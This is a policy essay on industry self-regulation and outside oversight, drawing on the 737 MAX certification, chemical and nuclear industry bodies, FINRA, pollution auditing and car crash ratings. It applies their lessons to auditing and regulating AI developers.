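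The usual explanation for why airlines avoid advertising their safety is that reminding passengers of crashes may drive customers away from the advertiser as well as its rivals. Passengers would also struggle to check an airline's claim to be safer. At one fatal crash per 3 million flights, an airline with 500,000 flights a year would have one about every six years. Even after a decade, its record might look no better than that of an airline twice as dangerous.

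Competition can affect safety even when companies don't advertise it. Airlines compete on fares and punctuality, and makers compete on fuel consumption and on how little retraining their planes require. All of these can create pressure to cut corners. A shared minimum standard limits how far a company can give in to that pressure, provided that the company can't decide for itself where the standard applies.

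### How Boeing classified MCAS

In June 2012 Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX as a new version of the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that the new engines differed in size and position from those on earlier 737s. To keep the handling consistent, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

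Boeing had commercial reasons to keep the 737 MAX similar to earlier 737s. Airbus was selling a more efficient version of its A320, and airlines wanted a competing plane that their pilots could fly without expensive training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if its pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

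According to the NTSB, Boeing classified unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". That meant it could happen as often as once in 100,000 hours, and the ban on catastrophic single failures didn't apply. Boeing let MCAS act on one sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, although the plane had two. If Boeing had classified the failure as catastrophic, the ban would have ruled out that design.

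The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would react immediately by adjusting the tail to relieve the force on the controls. Boeing first designed MCAS for rare high-speed turns and later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail about four times as far. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the safety assessments hadn't consistently kept up with these changes.

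### Who approved it

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, including a manufacturer's employees. Most aviation authorities delegate in a similar way, because manufacturers have many more specialists than the authorities do. For the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA delegated a high percentage of the approvals to a unit of the company's employees who acted on the agency's behalf. The FAA itself issued the certificate in March 2017.

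The FAA's own engineers didn't know enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. The FAA office that supervised Boeing was understaffed, and some of its engineers had limited experience with important parts of the project. The joint review also heard of signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who were acting for the FAA. Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft manual for pilots, so the FAA board that decided what training they needed wasn't fully aware of the system.

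On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta. Nine days later, the FAA issued an emergency order telling pilots which procedure to follow if the tail moved on its own. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reported that investigators suspected the MCAS software had pushed the planes' noses down because of a single faulty sensor. The FAA's (2021) list of safety problems it had required Boeing to fix began with dependence on one sensor, followed by repeated MCAS commands.

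### What the investigations found

The joint review concluded that the extent of delegation doesn't in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged and supervises the work. The reviewers were more worried that, as systems become more complex, a plane can comply with every rule and still be unsafe. Boeing had chosen to follow ARP4754A, the edition of SAE's development standard then in force, but the reviewers thought it could have done so more robustly. They also criticised the rule for modified aircraft, which requires a new assessment only of the parts that a change affects. The rule worked for separate changes but missed their combined effect on the plane and its crew.

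PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) summarised the review more bluntly, reporting that Boeing had withheld key information from pilots and regulators and that the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system.

In September 2020, the House committee went further, blaming pressure to compete with Airbus, faulty assumptions, concealment by Boeing, conflicts of interest among the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA, and the company's influence over the agency. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation of MCAS and had called the result catastrophic. Some of the employees representing the FAA knew about the test, but none told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

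The simulator result is the strongest evidence that the MAX crashes were foreseeable. Years before the first crash, Boeing had information that contradicted its main assumption about pilots. An FAA engineer with that information could have challenged the "major" classification and, therefore, the use of a single sensor. Delegation did the most damage at this point, because the people who knew about the test were paid only by Boeing, though they answered to both Boeing and the FAA.

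The Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) uses the 737 MAX as a warning against letting AI companies regulate themselves. But Boeing needed a certificate from a government agency that applied a strict rule and could ground its planes, so it wasn't regulating itself in the ordinary sense. The crashes show that a company can weaken even government oversight if it controls the information the regulator relies on. If AI companies formed a standards body with no government above it, the public would have less protection from the start than MAX passengers had.

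### After the MAX

Congress changed the certification law in December 2020. As the new law required, the FAA's 2024 guidance puts more emphasis on documenting how systems can fail and how long pilots take to respond. The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) required more aviation companies to run a formal system for finding and controlling hazards. The joint review had recommended that the FAA encourage such systems. Like other management standards, the requirement doesn't guarantee a safe product.

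On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers had removed the panel's four bolts at Boeing's factory to make a repair and hadn't put them back. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight in the factory, and criticised the FAA's supervision too. The approved design included the bolts, so a stricter design rule wouldn't have prevented the accident. A minimum safety standard for a manufactured product also needs someone to check that each unit matches the design.

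The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final airworthiness certificates for individual planes. This applied to the 737 MAX from 2019 and the 787 from 2022. The FAA began to return that power in September 2025, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternating weeks. The agency said this would free its inspectors to spend more time watching production. If the planes Boeing certifies have more defects than the planes the FAA certifies, the agency will also have evidence for taking the power back.

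### How far the comparison with AI goes

Nick Reese, a former official at the Department of Homeland Security, suggested judging AI companies as people judge airlines, by whether they go for years without a crash. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he pointed out that the public tolerates significant AI failures but not airline crashes.

Hunt's study supports some of this optimism. Hunt interviewed practitioners and examined how companies were using automation, and found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety as aviation adopts AI. Gupta describes the result as a gentle race to the top. Companies were using AI first for jobs such as predicting maintenance and planning routes, and were reluctant to let it control flights before standards existed. But a strong regulator already controlled these companies' access to the market, so the study is better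 evidence for having such a regulator than for trusting competitors without one. The MAX also limits the finding, because MCAS was fairly ordinary automation and commercial pressure still affected how Boeing presented it.

Boeing proposed the severity rating for an MCAS failure, and every later requirement depended on that rating. In a safety framework, a frontier AI developer likewise decides which capabilities are dangerous and whether its own model has them. The most useful lesson for AI is that an outside body with limited staff would probably do more good by checking the developer's classification, and the raw test results behind it, than by rereading all the paperwork that follows.

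AI has no agreed failure rate, and nobody has settled what the equivalent of a flight hour would be or how many catastrophic failure conditions a model has. An AI regulator could still require particular safeguards, and more testing where the possible harm is worse, before it had a reliable probability of failure. The British aviation regulators began with a rough estimate and an assumption, and the FAA has found other ways to regulate equipment whose failures it can't quantify.

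Choosing the threshold is a political decision. In a 2020 article in Communications of the ACM, Lala, Landwehr and Meyer criticised the goal of making self-driving cars as safe as human drivers, because it would mean accepting about 36,500 deaths a year in the United States alone.

The calculation is the harder part of this objection, because aviation reaches very small probabilities by combining parts that fail independently. If a developer uses one AI model to monitor another and both learned from similar data, the same unusual request may make both fail, just as one software fault disabled both flight computers. Software standards such as DO-178C don't solve this problem, because they require engineers to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and nobody wrote the billions of numbers inside a neural network to meet particular requirements. For now, AI developers can copy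 aviation's practice of matching safety effort to the severity of a failure more easily than its billion-to-one figure.

Another difference is that the MAX took almost five years to certify, while AI developers release new models every few months. Developers can argue that a model would be obsolete by the time it was approved. A regulator could keep the threshold fixed and assess only what had changed, as aviation does with modified aircraft, but the MAX shows how that can miss the combined effect of many small changes. Repeating the important tests on the whole model would be safer, and would cost less than retesting a plane because computers can run many of the tests in days. Speed can also help with safety, because a developer can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the developer's own computers, though it can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

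People also misuse AI on purpose, and aviation's numerical limits don't cover deliberate attacks. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one in a million ordinary requests. An attacker who discovers the wording that works can use it every time and share it with others, so the average failure rate is a poor measure of the danger. Aviation deals with attackers through separate measures, such as locked cockpit doors, passenger screening and RTCA's standards for aircraft security. AI would likewise need separate tests, one for accidents and another in which skilled people try to defeat the safeguards and report how much time and expertise it took.

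Aviation also learned from failures that were terrible but limited in size. Higgins counts more than 89,000 aircraft accidents and about 185,000 deaths since powered flight began, and investigators used the accidents to make later flights safer. If an AI system could help someone start an epidemic, even a few such cases would do too much harm for society to rely on learning from them. Higgins proposes an AI counterpart to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, with a button that lets users report unsafe answers to a shared organization as well as to the developer. Users could report the mistakes they notice, but an attacker who got what he wanted wouldn't report it, so the shared organization would also need developers' records of attempted misuse and of safeguards that nearly failed.

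The people at risk also differ. Airline passengers choose to fly, and their fear of crashes gives every airline a reason to support safety. But a hospital attacked with an AI model's help, as in the earlier example, may never have been the developer's customer. Customers' fear would therefore put less pressure on AI developers than on airlines, and a regulator would have to apply more. Planes can also kill people who never bought a ticket, and the FAA's definition of a failure condition covers effects on "other persons" as well as on the plane and its occupants. An AI rule could use the same definition.

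## Who checks compliance and what happens to a firm that fails

Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX, but the FAA could still ground the plane. Under many industry codes, by contrast, each company reports on its own compliance and faces no penalty if it falls short.

A penalty deters a company only if inspectors are likely to catch the violation. In the earlier example of two AI firms with a shared reputation, a penalty just above 3 would stop a firm from skipping its tests if inspectors caught every skipped test. If they caught only one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 30, nearly four times the 8 that an honest firm earns. Few authorities could collect that much, so better checking is often more realistic than bigger fines.

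### A code that nobody enforced

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The public blamed the whole chemical industry, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association responded in 1989 with a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices.

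The codes required companies to adopt certain practices but set no targets for the results. The pollution code required continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size, so a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did so in the programme's first decade.

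*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked anyway. It used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, which records what American factories emit, to study 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. It weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

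Companies with unusually high emissions were more likely to belong to Responsible Care. In one type of analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. In a stricter one, which looked only at changes within the same firm or facility, membership had no significant effect. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that the programme did harm, but they were more confident that it hadn't made members improve faster. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that the programme had not caused.

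The stricter analysis also had a weakness, because it relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) used a longer record, covering 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They also tried to separate the programme's effect from the effect of which companies chose to join. Suppose a company joins because local regulators are pressing its New Jersey plant. Its Louisiana plant then becomes a member too, for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. They used cases like this to compare members' plants with similar plants outside the programme.

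Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution at all the plants in the study was falling by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled out three to four years of that decline. The estimate depends on the assumption that pressure on one plant doesn't change pollution at its sister plants. That assumption would fail if a company developed a cleaner process in New Jersey and then used it in Louisiana. Still, neither study found a benefit from membership.

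The record on accidents is better. Estimates for the same years suggest that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants. Managers have more reason to act on advice about accidents because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on the neighbours.

Responsible Care made outside certification compulsory in 2005. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 facilities. These results can't rule out a small benefit,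 but they give little support to the idea that an outside audit is enough to reduce emissions or accidents. The certificates covered a company's management system, and the companies hired the certifiers themselves.

King has remained more hopeful. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he argues that successful programmes combine impartial checks with outside pressure, either from campaigners or the threat of regulation. He counts Responsible Care among the programmes his research helped to improve. The certification studies suggest that checks do little without outside pressure.

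### What AI companies did with their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models from theft and report publicly on safety, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they did.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked compliance afterwards. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored every company, agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

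| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% |
| Google | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% |
| Average of all 16 | 53.3% |
| Apple (lowest) | 13.3% |

A low score means that a company published too little evidence, but it may still have kept its promise. The companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight commitments, and some secrecy is reasonable because describing exactly how a company guards its models would help thieves.

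Some scores are also too generous. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated sound and images, averaging 92.2%, but half of them made no such products and got full marks automatically. Every company met the requirement to report what its models can do, which also helps advertise the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government.

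Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the lower figure must be right. No company scored above 66.7%, so with eleven zeros the average could not exceed about 21%.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, had an average score of 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. The forum may have helped its members keep their promises, or they may have scored higher because they are among the largest AI developers and have the most staff to write safety documents. Wang and colleagues had no earlier scores that could help separate these explanations. They kept the same cut-off date when they revised the paper in September 2025, so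 the scores describe the companies at the end of 2024.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. By November 2025, eight had not done so, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the other twelve companies' frameworks against risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was about 18%. A company that combined the best practices already in use among the twelve would have scored 54%.

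A company can also change a promise after making it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risks, graded nine developers. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* (2026) reports that the best grade was Anthropic's C+. WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. The institute has strong views and its grades involve judgement, but anyone can check whether a company has changed a published commitment by comparing the old and new texts.

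### Who pays the auditor

A third-party audit is supposed to provide an outside check on a company's compliance. But when the company chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a reason to please it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (2026) compares AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid agencies to rate their securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

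The best test of a remedy comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. The most polluting plants there had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. They chose about half at random to go through a new system:

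- The regulator's programme assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could no longer shop around.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which didn't depend on the result.
- Independent engineers went back to some of the plants without warning and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more.

The other plants kept the old system, in which audits were largely fictitious. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the independent engineers found that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as they might be if auditors had invented them to make clients appear compliant. Plants often paid less for an audit than honest measurements would have cost.

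Under the new system, in which plants didn't pay their auditors, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as complying when it wasn't. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they were more honest when the plant wasn't paying them. A reform that only removed dishonest auditors would have missed the problem, because the payment arrangement caused it.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This matters because truthful reports are of little use to the neighbours if pollution doesn't fall. The result also helps explain why certification achieved so little in Responsible Care, where none of the three changes applied.

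The experiment tested the changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment mattered more than the fee or the repeat visits. The regulator there could also already close plants, and did so in extreme cases. If the reports had gone to a trade association without that power, the auditors might have become just as honest without the plants becoming any cleaner.

### Nuclear operators and the hostages problem

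Supporters of self-regulation cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) more often than any other case. American nuclear utilities founded it in 1979, months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. They had seen one company's mistake turn the public against all of them, and expected that another accident at any plant could close the others too. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because every operator's future depended on the least careful one.

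About every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities visits each plant. They watch the operators at work, look for weaknesses and rate the plant from 1, the best, to 5. They know the job well enough to notice things that an inspector with a checklist might miss.

INPO's president presents the ratings at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly rated utility has to face competitors who know that his plant endangers theirs. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, and it insures only INPO members. A utility that left INPO would have to explain why to its lenders as well as its regulator.

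Embarrassment doesn't always make a company improve, though. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. With the plant earning nothing, INPO's criticism was much harder to ignore. INPO then told the company's board that management's recovery plan wasn't good enough, and the company's two most senior executives soon left.

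The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) can take its concerns about a plant to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox note that INPO has twice shown its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which ordered a shutdown in one of the cases. An operator who argues with INPO therefore knows that the NRC could shut the plant down. The chemical association had no comparable regulator to turn to.

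Rees considered INPO highly successful, and the number of emergency shutdowns at American reactors did fall steeply in the 1980s. But the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, which may explain some of the fall. Every American operator joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for Responsible Care.

Both bodies have also missed serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only an inner lining about three eighths of an inch thick was holding back the cooling water. The leak had gone on for years while INPO and the NRC were both inspecting the plant. The NRC had wanted the reactor shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let the owner run it for several more weeks.

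INPO keeps its ratings and reports secret from the public. In 1992, in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, a federal appeals court allowed the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. Secrecy encourages operators to speak frankly, much as confidential reporting encourages pilots to. It also means that people who live near a plant can't learn its rating, and have to trust that embarrassment will push chief executives to keep the plant safe.

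Like nuclear utilities, AI developers are few and share a reputation, but they compete with each other for customers. Most American utilities in the 1980s were local monopolies with state-regulated prices, so they could let engineers from other utilities inspect their plants for INPO without losing customers. An AI developer that did the same would expose its most valuable secrets to its closest competitors. An AI version of INPO would therefore probably need its own permanent inspectors rather than staff on loan from rival developers.

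### FINRA and the agency above it

Unlike INPO, FINRA can put a member out of business. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels can't simply carry on as a non-member. FINRA can also fine firms, make them repay customers, and suspend or bar individual brokers. In June 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million, partly for giving them misleading information. It was the largest penalty FINRA had ever imposed.

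The industry pays for all this, mainly through fees, and holds ten seats on the board. Small, medium-sized and large firms elect seven of those ten governors. Public governors must outnumber industry governors, but the Council on Foreign Relations describes a worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors' interests change over time. For example, a retired bank executive may qualify as a public governor but still see issues as a banker would.

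The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises FINRA. It approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from firms that FINRA punishes, which can then go to court. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, argue that FINRA functions only because the SEC supervises it and because it enforces laws that Congress passed as well as the industry's own standards. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision.

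The SEC's supervision has mattered in practice. In the early 1990s FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar. In 1994 two outside economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, used a database to show that dealers in many leading stocks almost never quoted odd eighths, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more. Investors paid the difference on every trade. The SEC investigated and in 1996 censured the NASD for failing to police its own members. The NASD also had to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and give the public more say in how it was run.

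FINRA's later record is mixed. In 2009 its own special review concluded that it had missed chances to uncover Allen Stanford's fraud, in which he sold investors billions of dollars of bogus certificates of deposit. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used the disciplinary records FINRA publishes on brokers and advisers and found that about 7% of advisers had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year. FINRA's records are good enough to identify repeat offenders, but many still work with customers.

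According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, finds "little evidence" that FINRA has policed brokers adequately even under SEC oversight, and expects an AI equivalent without a government agency overseeing it to be weaker still. That judgement may be too harsh, since nobody knows how much misconduct there would be without FINRA, and the SEC also missed frauds. But FINRA's critics could use its published records to make their case, which INPO's critics cannot do.

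### How a threat can work without being carried out

The NRC seldom shuts down a plant at INPO's prompting, and the SEC doesn't repeat most of FINRA's investigations. DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005), in *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, explain why a government agency could still make a significant difference.

In one model of self-regulation, brokers might cheat their customers, and an association of brokers decides how often to investigate and what penalties to impose. Brokers then compete for customers by offering contracts. A broker would like to attract business by promising strict honesty, but the promise isn't convincing without enforcement behind it. When enforcement is lax, customers have to leave a broker with more of the profit so that cheating isn't worth the risk. Members therefore earn more if their association investigates less, even if nobody cheats. Control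 over enforcement gives the brokers some of the power of a cartel, even though they compete on everything else.

A government agency that acts for the customers and has its own power to investigate can lead the association to investigate more, even if the agency never investigates anything itself. In an invented example, customers want the association to investigate 30 of every 100 suspicious transactions, while its members want 10. Government investigations cost more, so the agency steps in only if the association investigates fewer than 20. Members don't want the agency in their offices, so the association investigates 20, twice as many as it would without the agency.

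If a budget cut means the agency would step in only below 12, the association can drop to 12. Nobody will see the agency do less, because it wasn't intervening before. So it makes little sense to judge a supervisor by how often it intervenes, or to cut its staff because the industry seems to be policing itself.

The model also suggests that the threat of government intervention has a limited effect. The association does just enough to keep the government out, which in the example is still 10 investigations fewer than customers want. The agency in the model is also on the customers' side, and one captured by the industry would pose no threat. For AI, the agency's legal duties would also have to cover people other than customers whom an AI system could harm.

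### Who would audit AI developers

American states have begun to write this kind of checking into law. They differ on who picks the auditor, who pays and what the auditor checks, and several of their choices repeat arrangements that have failed elsewhere.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, mostly relies on developers to report on themselves. Ramzanali and Lenhart explain that it requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to state officials, as California's SB 53 already does. Each developer largely writes its own standard, and the law doesn't require an audit. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

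For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, about the smallest the law covers, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue. That is probably enough to make a company file its reports on time, since filing costs little and officials can easily tell when a report is missing. It is too little to make a company delay a valuable model. If the delay would cost $50 million, even the $3 million penalty wouldn't change the decision, even if the company were certain to be caught. A developer might still comply to protect its reputation, but compliance would then depend on the same motive as the White House commitments.

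Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require developers to hire independent auditors. Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, says the annual compliance audits start in 2028. The company under audit will choose and pay its auditor, as in Gujarat before the experiment. If a compliance audit only checks that a developer has followed its own safety framework, a developer with a vague framework will pass more easily than one with a demanding framework. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored were often too vague for a reader to tell whether a company had kept to them.

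An annual audit can still catch a company that promises a test and doesn't run it. The Responsible Care companies faced no such audit in the 1990s. Anyone relying on an Illinois audit should check who approved the auditor, what share of the auditor's income comes from the developer being audited, and whether an adverse report has any consequence beyond another report.

California has considered two other models. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the attorney general license private organizations to certify AI developers. Each organization would have proposed its own standard for the attorney general to approve, and developers could have chosen whether to seek certification and from which organization. The attorney general could have withdrawn the licence of an organization that did its job badly. The bill offered a reward instead of a penalty, giving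 certified developers a defence if they were sued for harm caused by their models. By December 2026, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart, California was about to start designating and overseeing independent organizations that verify AI risks.

A public licence is better than letting anybody call themselves an auditor. But if several organizations compete for developers' business and each has its own standard, a developer can choose the easiest, and an organization that becomes stricter may lose clients. A legal defence makes it more tempting to choose a lenient organization, because the certificate would protect the developer in court as well as impress its customers. The defence would also weaken lawsuits by outsiders whom a model harms, and the threat of those lawsuits gives developers a reason to be careful. The attorney general could limit these problems by approving one minimum standard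 for all the organizations.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1405 in the same year. Its 2025 text would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and would set up a public channel for complaints about their misconduct. Clients would still choose and pay their auditors. Enrolment makes it possible to remove a bad auditor, as FINRA can bar a broker, but a register alone wouldn't have solved the problem in Gujarat, where the same auditors were honest or dishonest depending on who was paying them.

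A draft federal bill that Anthropic privately shared with lawmakers would have let companies pay the evaluators who check their models, and would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the bill after critics objected to the leaked text.

The Gujarat system would be fairly easy to write into any of these laws. Each developer would pay into a fund, a public body would assign the auditor, and a second team would repeat a sample of the tests. Repeating a test on an AI model is in some ways easier than climbing a chimney to measure smoke, provided the second team can use the same version of the model. The law would have to guarantee that access. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, outside evaluators currently see only what a developer chooses to show them, one release at a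 time and under a confidentiality agreement.

Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a good supply of auditors, while there may be five or six leading AI developers and not many more teams able to test their models. Many of the people on those teams have worked for one of the developers or hope to. With so few auditors, each would soon be assigned to the same developer again and could expect to need its goodwill. A public body could employ some experts of its own for the repeat tests, pay them salaries that don't depend on any developer, and bar them from joining a company they had recently audited.

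## What competition on safety has achieved in cars and in AI

Audits and penalties can hold a firm to a minimum standard, but they give it little reason to exceed it. Crash ratings have given carmakers that reason for almost thirty years. The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP), whose members include governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups, crash-tests new models, publishes the results and awards each model up to five stars, but it can't stop a model from being sold.

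### How a crash rating works

Since 1998, European law has required any new type of car to protect its occupants when it hits a barrier at 56 km/h. Euro NCAP published its first ratings in 1997, using a similar test at 64 km/h. The faster crash involves about 31% more energy, because energy rises with the square of speed. Euro NCAP also publishes its test procedures, so a carmaker can run the same crash before it launches a model.

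The first results embarrassed the industry. The Rover 100, a small car whose design dated from 1980, earned one star. Its sales collapsed and Rover stopped making it within a year, though such an old model might not have lasted much longer. Carmakers objected that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars, but a Volvo earned four a few months later. In 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five.

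Euro NCAP adds tests and raises its thresholds so that a five-star rating stays meaningful as cars improve. It announces the schedule years ahead so engineers can design the next model to meet the new requirements. The Fiat Punto earned five stars in 2005 and none in 2017. By then the tests were much harder and rival cars had improved, though the Punto itself hadn't become more dangerous.

Ratings can also make it easier to introduce a stricter law. Euro NCAP began testing automatic emergency braking in 2014, and the EU made it compulsory on new types of car in 2022. Many European models already had the system before the law required it, so the law mostly affected makers that had not yet fitted it. In the United States, 20 carmakers promised in 2016 to fit the system without waiting for a rule.

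### Stars and real injuries

A rating is useful only if cars with more stars protect people better on the road. Researchers can't simply compare deaths in five-star and two-star cars, because different people drive them in different places. Swedish researchers avoided this problem by studying collisions between two cars, in which both drivers go through the same crash.

Suppose in a set of such collisions both drivers are hurt in 100 cases, only the driver of the better-rated car in 150, and only the other driver in 250. Then 250 drivers of better-rated cars are hurt, compared with 350 drivers of the other cars, so the risk is about 29% lower in the better-rated cars. The researchers also corrected for weight, because a heavier car protects its own driver but increases the risk to the other.

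*How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks?* (Lie and Tingvall, 2002) found that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer than cars with two stars or no rating. *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* (Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall, 2010) found that the risk of death was 68% lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, with a margin of error of 32 percentage points. The risk of any injury was only 10% lower.

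These studies can't show how much of the improvement Euro NCAP caused, because the law became stricter and engineers learned more about crashes in the same years. The studies do show that a buyer who pays more for a five-star car generally gets a safer one, which must be true before firms can compete on safety.

### What the stars left out

Engineers concentrate on what a test measures. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates cars in the United States, introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and carmakers strengthened that corner. In 2016 the institute ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had its top rating for the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn the same rating. The institute then began rating the passenger's side too.

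People outside the car benefited less. Until 2009, Euro NCAP rated pedestrian protection separately, and many makers advertised five stars for cars that protected pedestrians poorly. Euro NCAP then made the overall rating depend partly on pedestrian protection, so such a car could no longer earn five stars. Pastor (2013), who studied German accidents, estimated that a pedestrian hit by a car with a high pedestrian score was 35% less likely to die than one hit by a car with a low score, so the tests do measure something real. In 2020 Euro NCAP also began to deduct points from cars that would do too much damage to the other car in a collision.

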